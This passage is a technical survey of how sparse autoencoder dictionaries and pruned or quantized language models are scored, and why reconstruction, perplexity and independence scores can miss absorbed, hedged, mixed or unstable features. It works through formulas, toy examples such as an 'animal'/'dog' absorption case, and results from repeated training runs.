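# Auditing the Representations of Sparse and Compressed Models Beyond Reconstruction and Independence Scores

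## Sparse and compressed representations and their usual scores

Neural networks such as language models pass long lists of numbers from one layer to the next, and nobody assigns those numbers a meaning in advance. To work out what the numbers represent, interpretability researchers often rewrite each list as a combination of a few recurring patterns, hoping that each pattern corresponds to one concept. This is called a sparse representation because nearly all of the available patterns are off at any moment. Engineers who deploy large models often shrink them by deleting some of the weights (the numbers learned in training) or storing them less precisely, which produces a compressed model. Both sparse representations and compressed models are usually scored on how closely they reproduce the original, and learned patterns are also scored on how little they overlap. A fuller audit also tests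 whether particular concepts were preserved, because the usual scores can be high even when they were not.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is the activation. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept, such as French text or a mention of a dog. A team at Anthropic worked from this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and showed that small trained networks can represent more features than their activations have dimensions. This is superposition. In symbols, an activation $x$ is a sum

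$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where the $f_j$ are feature directions, $m$ is larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any one token.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the arrows for red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart. Three arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a measurement along the red arrow also picks up the other colours. Pure green, for example, gives a reading of −0.5 for red. The network can remove that false reading by setting negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU. But when red and green occur together, the reading for red is 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works only if features seldom occur together.

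Superposition is one explanation of why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for interpretation. It also affects how hard the features are to recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for a sparse solution can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. Both results assume that the feature directions are known, but in a trained network researchers usually have to estimate them from the activations.

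### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for that estimate. It is a small network with two halves. For an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ learned directions, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the encoder and decoder as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

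Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one latent. The latent's row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines when it fires, and its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the row and the column separately, so a latent can have the right direction and still fire at the wrong times.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

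The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the latents and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Developers also fix the length of each decoder column, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns.

Sparse autoencoder training aims to limit L0, the average number of latents active at once. Because a count has no useful gradient, training penalizes the sum of the latents' strengths instead, which weakens correct latents along with the rest. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect on a toy model by keeping the choice of active latents fixed and refitting only their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5%, which closed 91.2% of the autoencoder's reconstruction gap.

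Later designs control sparsity differently, or change what the dictionary has to do:

- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and zeroes the rest, which sets L0 directly and removes the need for a penalty.
- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch, so one token can use more than $k$ latents if another uses fewer.
- JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent a learned threshold, below which it outputs zero and above which its value passes through unchanged.
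- Matryoshka autoencoders, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation with its own latents alone.

### Pruning, quantization and weight-sparse training

Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning, the simplest rule, removes the weights closest to zero. The trouble is that a small weight matters a good deal if it multiplies a large input, and large language models have a few inputs about a hundred times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Wanda, which scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

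$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the size of input $j$ over a small sample of text. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights of each output separately, with no retraining.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. The plainest version is round-to-nearest, which Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applies to each output channel separately. With $b$ bits, a weight $w$ becomes

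$$w' = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w / s), \qquad s = \frac{M}{2^{b-1} - 1}$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute weight in the channel and $s$ is the step between neighbouring stored values. With four bits the divisor is 7. If the largest weight in a channel is 0.7, the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and a weight of 0.04 disappears. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded values more carefully to reduce the error.

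Weight-sparse training is instead meant to make a model easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and zeroed all but the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, and the part of the model needed for a simple task (the circuit) was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. These models take a great deal of compute to train and run for what they can do, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

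### Reconstruction scores

For an autoencoder the most direct score is the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. It is cheap, and it is also what training minimises. Its raw size depends on the scale of the activations, so most papers convert it to explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the mean. The quantity subtracted from 1 is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is also reported on its own.

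*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a value near 1 to mean that the decomposition keeps nearly all of the information in the original. That is a fair reading of the sum, but the individual terms can still be wrong. Bal's toy model represented 22 known features in eight dimensions, so the learned dictionary could be checked against them. With about 13 latents active per input, a TopK autoencoder had a squared error of 0.00031, but only 11% of the features had a closely matching direction in the dictionary. With four active, the error was 34 times larger, but every feature had a match. The extra latents made it easier to reconstruct the input accurately using directions that didn't match the features.

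Explained variance also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses that variation. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that used 593 latents for the highest-variance direction at one site, although disturbing that direction had no effect on the model's output beyond the first token.

A second kind of score addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the model. The tester replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at one layer, lets the model finish its computation, and records how well it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, define loss recovered as

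$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. The score shows whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs for prediction, which squared error cannot.

Replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well against that baseline. If zeros raise the loss from 2 to 12, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.2 scores 98%. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, it scored 98.2%, yet the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead, so their scores can't be compared with scores that use zeros. *Jumping Ahead* avoids the issue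 by reporting the increase in loss directly.

Researchers adopted these scores because no one has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Their working assumption was that a dictionary forced to be both accurate and sparse would have to find those features. So papers usually plot reconstruction against L0, and a new design counts as progress if it reconstructs better at the same L0. The assumption fails in the extreme case, because a dictionary of unlimited size could assign a separate latent to every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly with one latent active, yet explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as a necessary but not sufficient test.

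For compressed models the counterpart is perplexity. Over a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 5.68 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. After Sun and colleagues removed half of its weights, its perplexity was 7.26 with Wanda and 17.29 with magnitude pruning, so the score quickly distinguishes a usable method from a bad one. Measuring perplexity requires no labelled data, and *Four Over Six* (2025), which tests a four-bit number format, notes that many regard it as steadier than accuracy on benchmark tasks.

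Engineers usually report task accuracy as well. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) gives the quantized model's accuracy as a percentage of the 16-bit original's, weighted by the number of questions in each dataset. Perplexity and accuracy can rank compression methods differently. In *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity when quantized with GPTQ than with AWQ, but AWQ gave higher accuracy on four reasoning and science benchmarks at the same file size.

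### Independence scores

If two latents mean the same thing, one of them is redundant, and if they overlap partly, neither is easy to label. Independence scores try to put a number on this. The cheapest compares directions and needs only the decoder's weights, with no data at all. For decoder columns $w_i$ and $w_j$, the average over all pairs of latents is

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left| \frac{\langle w_i, w_j \rangle}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert w_j \rVert} \right|$$

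Each term is the absolute cosine similarity of two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for using decoder directions rather than encoder directions, because the decoder shows what a latent contributes, while the shape of the activation distribution distorts the encoder.

In toy models with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that the average, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$, was lowest when L0 matched the true number of active features, so it can help in choosing L0. It is much weaker as evidence that a dictionary is good. When there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap, and the theory that Shi and colleagues review gives a minimum for the total squared overlap. For 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, a size that researchers have used on Gemma-2-2B, this minimum corresponds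 to a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0205. Random directions give 0.0208, so a dictionary that has learned nothing is almost as "independent" as any dictionary of that size can be.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that standard autoencoder designs tend to produce directions nearly at right angles whatever the data, so a low cosine score may reflect the design more than the concepts. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) had the opposite problem when it used very small dictionaries to sort reasoning steps into categories. The cosines were close to 1 in every configuration, and the researchers dropped the score because it could not distinguish one set of categories from another.

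Another approach looks at when latents fire. The correlation between latents $i$ and $j$ over a set of tokens $t$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (z_{ti} - \bar{z}_i)(z_{tj} - \bar{z}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_{ti} - \bar{z}_i)^2 \, \sum_t (z_{tj} - \bar{z}_j)^2}}$$

This catches duplicates that always fire together even if their directions differ. To summarise a whole dictionary, *From Flat to Hierarchical* collects the strengths in a matrix $Z$, rescales the eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z$ to values $\tilde{\lambda}_i$ that sum to 1, and computes the effective rank $\exp(-\sum_i \tilde{\lambda}_i \log \tilde{\lambda}_i)$. A low value means the same few combinations of latents recur.

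Correlation works on pairs and can miss dependence within larger groups. Suppose latents A and B each fire on half of all tokens, independently, and C fires exactly when one of A and B does but not both. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet any two of the three determine the third. Total correlation detects this:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z) = \sum_j H(z_j) - H(z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. It is zero only if all the latents are fully independent, and in the example it is one bit. The measure became popular in earlier work on variational autoencoders, which typically had a handful of latents. With tens of thousands, the joint entropy is impractical to estimate. There is also a question of whether zero is the right target. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" almost never fire on the same token, so they are dependent, and they should be.

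The same earlier work produced disentanglement scores, which compare latents with known causes of the data, typically on computer-drawn images in which shape, colour and position vary separately. For each factor, the mutual information gap finds the two latents that carry the most information about it and divides the difference between those two amounts by the factor's entropy. A large gap means that one latent carries much more information about the factor than any other. These scores are closer than any measure of overlap to what people mean by "one latent, one concept", but they need data whose factors are known in advance, which ordinary text lacks. Independence cannot make up for missing labels in general, because many different dictionaries can account for the same data unless something else narrows the choice, as Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Modal Redundancy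 and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*.

### Failures that an audit has to find

A representation can do well on the scores above and still go wrong in at least six ways:

- A concept is missing. On synthetic data with 3,200 known features, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.
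- Two concepts are merged. If dogs and leashes often appear together in the data and L0 is set wrongly, the "dog" latent may come to include some "leash" as well.
- A concept is absorbed. A latent for words that start with S fires on most of them but stays silent on a few, because more specific latents have taken those over.
- A latent is mislabelled. One that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" can get a high automated score with the label "stop", although it ignores most uses of that word.
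- A latent is causally inert. Its direction matches a feature, but it never fires when the feature is present, so switching it off changes nothing. Bal found this for 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 of 22 in a degraded one.
- Compression damages a feature. When Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B to seven bits, perplexity improved by 5.6%, while 18.7% of the active latents no longer closely followed their original firing pattern.

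## Why many decompositions score equally well, in theory and in repeated training

Several of those failures occur because more than one dictionary fits the activations equally well, even with unlimited data, and the scores can't show which one matches the model's own features. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Mathematicians have worked out which extra assumptions remove the problem, and interpretability researchers have looked for it in practice by training the same autoencoder several times and comparing the results.

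### Rotating independent factors

Suppose two hidden factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the activation is $x = As$. Take any rotation matrix $R$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity,

$$x = As = (AR^\top)(Rs)$$

The rotated factors $Rs$ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If $s_1$ is the size of an object and $s_2$ its brightness, a rotation by 45 degrees gives $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_2 - s_1)/\sqrt{2}$, each an equal mixture of size and brightness. Both descriptions reconstruct $x$ exactly, and both have a total correlation of zero. If the columns of $A$ are at right angles and equally long, so are the columns of $AR^\top$. More data doesn't help tell the two descriptions apart, because they imply the same distribution of activations.

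The same trick works for any independent continuous factors. Each can be converted to a Gaussian, rotated together with the others, and converted back, which again yields independent factors that mix the original ones. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that learning disentangled factors without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data. Their experiments agreed with the theorem. The methods they tested produced the statistical properties that their losses encouraged, but the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores sometimes identify different representations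 as disentangled.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse autoencoders use sparsity as the extra assumption. If two features are at right angles and only one is active at a time, every activation lies on one of two lines. A rotated dictionary needs two latents to reach points that the true dictionary reaches with one, so its L0 is higher and the rotation is detectable. A round Gaussian cloud has no such lines, so L0 can't detect a rotation there.

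How far this helps depends on how much the directions overlap. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two columns of a known dictionary. A theorem by Donoho and Elad from 2003, which *Sparse but Wrong* reviews, guarantees that a representation with $k$ active latents is the only one that sparse if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

For 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, $\mu$ cannot be smaller than 0.0205, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active latents. For random directions, the largest cosine is about 0.14, and the guarantee covers only four. Recovery often works well beyond this worst-case bound, but the bound is far below the roughly 200 active latents per token at which *Sparse but Wrong* got its best probing results on Gemma-2-2B.

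In practice the dictionary is unknown too. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which it is nevertheless unique, for a model that uses $M$ features in total:

- **Sparsity.** Every activation is a combination of at most $K$ feature directions, with strengths that are never negative.
- **Separation.** For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries satisfies $\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$. Two different sparse combinations therefore never produce the same activation.
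- **Richness.** Every set of $K$ features occurs together somewhere in the data, with strengths that vary freely.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, or with the same $M$ and $K$. A smaller dictionary could do so only with at least $2K$ active latents on some input. The theorem doesn't rule out a larger dictionary with the same $K$, and researchers usually make their dictionaries as large as their computing resources allow.

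Richness is the condition that real data most clearly violate. Every dog is an animal, so no input has "dog" active and "animal" inactive. When concepts nest in this way, a second dictionary can also reconstruct the data exactly.

### A worked example of absorption

Let "animal" be active on 20% of inputs and "dog" on 5%, always together with "animal". Their directions $f_a$ and $f_d$ are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when active. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. In an absorbing dictionary, the "dog" latent has the direction $(f_a + f_d)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$, so it alone adds $f_a + f_d$ to the reconstruction. The "animal" latent still has direction $f_a$, but it fires only on the 15% of inputs where "animal" is active without "dog".

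| | Faithful | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average sum of strengths | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Firing correlation | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| Total correlation (bits) | 0.124 | 0.012 |
| Cosine between directions | 0 | 0.71 |

The absorbing and faithful dictionaries reconstruct equally well. The absorbing dictionary is sparser, by both the number of active latents and their total strength, and its latents are closer to independent. The faithful dictionary scores better only on the cosine. Yet the absorbing dictionary's "animal" latent, used as a detector, would miss a quarter of all animals, and switching it off would leave the animal component of every dog unchanged.

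Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that this preference is general. At equal reconstruction, the usual penalty on strengths is always lower when the specific latent takes over some of the general direction, because $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ is smaller than $a + b$. A TopK limit also favors absorption, which frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

They propose a penalty that depends on a whole batch instead of one input. For pairs of latents with similar directions, it adds up the overall size of each latent's strengths across the batch. In the animal example, the sum of root-mean-square strengths is $\sqrt{0.20} + \sqrt{0.05} = 0.67$ for the faithful dictionary and $\sqrt{0.15} + \sqrt{0.10} = 0.70$ for the absorbing one, so the penalty now correctly favors the faithful dictionary. The proof requires the general feature to carry enough of the total strength. Jin and colleagues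 checked 4,555 cases of absorption in a dictionary of 65,536 latents and found that 88.1% met this condition.

The cosine's success in the table also depends on how strong the dog component is relative to the animal component. If it is $c$ times as strong, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1 + c^2}$, as in the absorption model from *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026). At $c = 3$ the cosine falls to 0.32, although the "animal" latent misses just as many dogs. The paper also proves that similarity of direction and similarity of firing place no limit on each other, even when reconstruction is exact, so an audit that measures only one cannot determine the other. Two latents can share a direction but never fire together, as when one concept is split between two contexts, or they can always fire together but point at right angles.

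The absorbing dictionary in the example is exact only because the strengths of "animal" and "dog" keep a fixed ratio. If they could vary separately, a single combined latent would leave some error.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a dictionary with enough latents for both features. With too few, a different error appears, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for the animal and dog data, and uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If that direction is exactly $f_a$, the reconstruction loses the dog component on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. The direction $0.96 f_a + 0.29 f_d$ reduces the average error to 0.035, because it captures part of every dog while only slightly misrepresenting every animal. Training on squared error therefore mixes some of the dog feature into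 the animal latent.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because the latent fires on the same 20% of inputs whether or not it mixes the features. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for features that co-occur in the same three-to-one proportion, and the best direction was a mixture both with and without a penalty. The penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated but not nested, because the mixed latent then fired on extra inputs, which increased the loss. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the other feature, and the penalty again had no effect.

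Absorption affects when the general latent fires but not its direction, while hedging affects both by about the same amount. Hedging also requires only that concepts be correlated, and nearly every concept in language is correlated with another.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old latent had been representing part of a missing feature, its direction should move when that feature gets its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the figure for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was worst in the small dictionaries but never reached zero. In one case, a new latent fired on style sheet links in web pages, and the old latent that changed most was for the HTML attribute "rel", which those links contain.

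Dictionary size is therefore hard to choose, since a wider dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders face the same trade-off. Their nested design discourages absorption, but their small inner dictionaries cause hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 made the two errors roughly cancel, leaving a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several test scores, but a single weight can't balance the errors for every feature.

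### Choosing the wrong L0

Even when a dictionary has enough latents, setting L0 too low can make a wrong dictionary reconstruct better than the correct one. *Sparse but Wrong* generated data from 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time, and trained an autoencoder with L0 set to 5. The autoencoder's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with all 50 directions correct and the same limit of five active latents. On a plot of reconstruction against L0, the correct dictionary would look much worse than the trained one, which had mixed features together.

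Training can't find the correct dictionary in that situation, and it doesn't stay there even if it starts there. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, the researchers started from the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8. The latents moved away from it and took on parts of the features they were correlated with. An accompanying proof shows that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might acquire a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature because the two seldom occur together.

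Too high an L0 also mixes features, but less thoroughly. In the 50-feature data, many latents stayed correct when L0 was 18, whereas every latent was affected when it was 5. How L0 changes during training also matters. An autoencoder whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, and the average cosine between decoder directions gives only rough guidance. On Llama-3.2-1B the average had a clear minimum, but at one layer of Gemma-2-2B it was nearly flat over a wide range. For both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where the cosines began to climb. Many publicly available dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so if the toy results carry over, mixed latents are common in the dictionaries researchers use. There may also be no single right value,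 since at an L0 of 750 Gemma's latents showed signs that the setting was too high for some and too low for others.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) avoids fixing L0 in advance. For each input, its autoencoder adds latents until the vector of their strengths has the same length as the activation, which is the right length if the active directions are nearly at right angles. This rule can't detect absorption. On a dog, the faithful dictionary has strengths of 1 and 1 and the absorbing one has a single strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so both vectors have the correct length. *Sparse but Wrong* also notes that the method tends to give a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical.

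### Penalising overlap between directions

Since cosine similarity was the one score that identified the faithful dictionary, an obvious remedy is to make it part of training. OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues proposed in 2025, penalises the cosine similarity between decoder columns. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) similarly adds the squared inner products between columns to the loss:

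$$\ell(x) = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2} + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{tril}(D^\top D) \rVert_F^2$$

where $D$ holds the decoder columns and $\mathrm{tril}$ keeps the lower triangle of the matrix, so that each pair counts once.

Such a penalty counteracts absorption in the animal example, because the absorbing "dog" latent must give up its animal component to reduce the overlap. Jin and colleagues accept that OrtSAE addresses absorption in this intuitive sense, but object that it does so indirectly, since absorption is a fault in when latents fire and the penalty acts only on their directions. They add that it has no theoretical guarantee against absorption or splitting.

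Rotating a set of perpendicular directions of equal length leaves them perpendicular, so the penalty is the same for a correct dictionary and a rotated one, and the method has to rely on sparsity to distinguish them. The model's own features may also overlap, since superposition forces some of them to and related concepts may share a component for good reason. In that case, the penalty would remove real structure. A low cosine is also weaker evidence about a dictionary that was trained to have low cosines, so an auditor would need some other test, such as checking whether the "animal" latent fires on dogs.

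### How much recurs when training is repeated

If training reliably found a model's true features, two runs with different random starting weights should end with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They changed only the random seed and kept the data and its order the same.

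Latents come in no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them across runs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for encoder weights and once for decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run.

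Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had an automated interpretability score of 0.87. Its best match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but each run evidently lacked some interpretable features that appeared in another run.

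Overlap rose with longer training and fell with more latents or more of them active at once. Autoencoders trained with the penalty on strengths were more consistent than TopK ones, even at matched sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Suvorikova and colleagues trained five TopK autoencoders on a tiny model of children's stories. Their reconstruction scores were nearly equal, with between 14.3% and 14.7% of the variance unexplained, but their latents did not correspond one to one. To compare two dictionaries, the researchers took each latent's share of the total squared strength and distributed it among latents in the other dictionary that fire on the same inputs. One latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" sent almost 99% of its share to a single counterpart. That contribution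 made up only 55% of the counterpart's own share, so the counterpart also represented something else.

With larger dictionaries on three models, they also found that the weakest latents, which together held 10% of the squared strength, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between runs. The strongest latents, which held 50%, accounted for only 16–29%. Reconstruction error depends mostly on the strong latents, so two dictionaries can differ a good deal in the rest and still score the same.

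Training many runs takes a lot of compute, but a single run may be enough to check which latents are stable. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that six simple statistics from one run can predict which latents of a TopK autoencoder will recur. The best predictor was how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is. Latents with many others pointing in similar directions were more stable than isolated ones. Scores that reward low overlap would then favour the latents that are least likely to reappear.

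### Whether the latents are basic units

Repeated runs test whether a dictionary is unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) also asked whether a dictionary is complete and whether its latents are atomic, meaning they can't be broken into simpler ones. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic.

One test of completeness moves latents one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improves reconstruction adds something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already represented there. In GPT-2 Small, latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 mostly improved reconstruction. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of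 them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had noticeably higher error on inputs containing that phrase.

Larger dictionaries may recover missing features, but they also tend to combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for each object. A dictionary of nine can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent and activate only one per object, which is sparser and just as accurate.

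Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. They used 2,304 latents to describe the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four active for each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts therefore carry information about the latent, but the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. An interpretable decomposition also does not prove that GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein" from those parts. The researchers don't rule out canonical units, but they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

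### Consistency as a score

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose to report agreement between runs as a standard score. For two dictionaries with $n$ columns each, $w_i$ and $w'_i$, scaled to length 1, it is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching $\pi$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \langle w_i, w'_{\pi(i)} \rangle \right|$$

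A value near 1 means that independent runs learned nearly the same directions. The score can be computed without labels, and it would reveal differences that explained variance misses. The average can still hide a mix of perfect matches and complete mismatches, so the full distribution of similarities is worth reporting.

However, dictionaries from different runs could be highly consistent and still be wrong in the same way. In the animal example, every run is under the same pressure to absorb "dog", and when L0 is too low, every run is pushed towards the same mixtures of correlated features. Low consistency is therefore good evidence that some latents depend on chance, but high consistency rules out only chance, not a shared bias. Song and colleagues suggest checking the score on data with known features, to see whether runs that agree with each other also recover those features.

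### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that there may be a fixed set of atomic features after all, and that dictionaries differ because each is too small to contain all of them. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for every atom after the $m$ most common. Their recovery principle states that a dictionary of size $m$ whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible will contain atom $i$, to a close approximation, whenever

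$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the threshold. The theorem assumes that $k$ matches the true number of active features and that no feature always occurs with another. A further theorem covers nested features, provided that the strengths of the general and specific features vary separately, so that a combined latent can't stand in for both. In that case the theorem guarantees the right firing patterns, but the direction of "dog" remains free to shift by a multiple of "animal". The researchers have published proofs checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

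Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two models that turn a text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK autoencoders on 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

**Features in small dictionaries should persist in all larger ones.** In a 4,096-latent dictionary, 73% of directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Matching by firing pattern instead gave 60% and 66%.

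**Dictionaries trained on different data should share features that are common in both.** Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and typically 1%.

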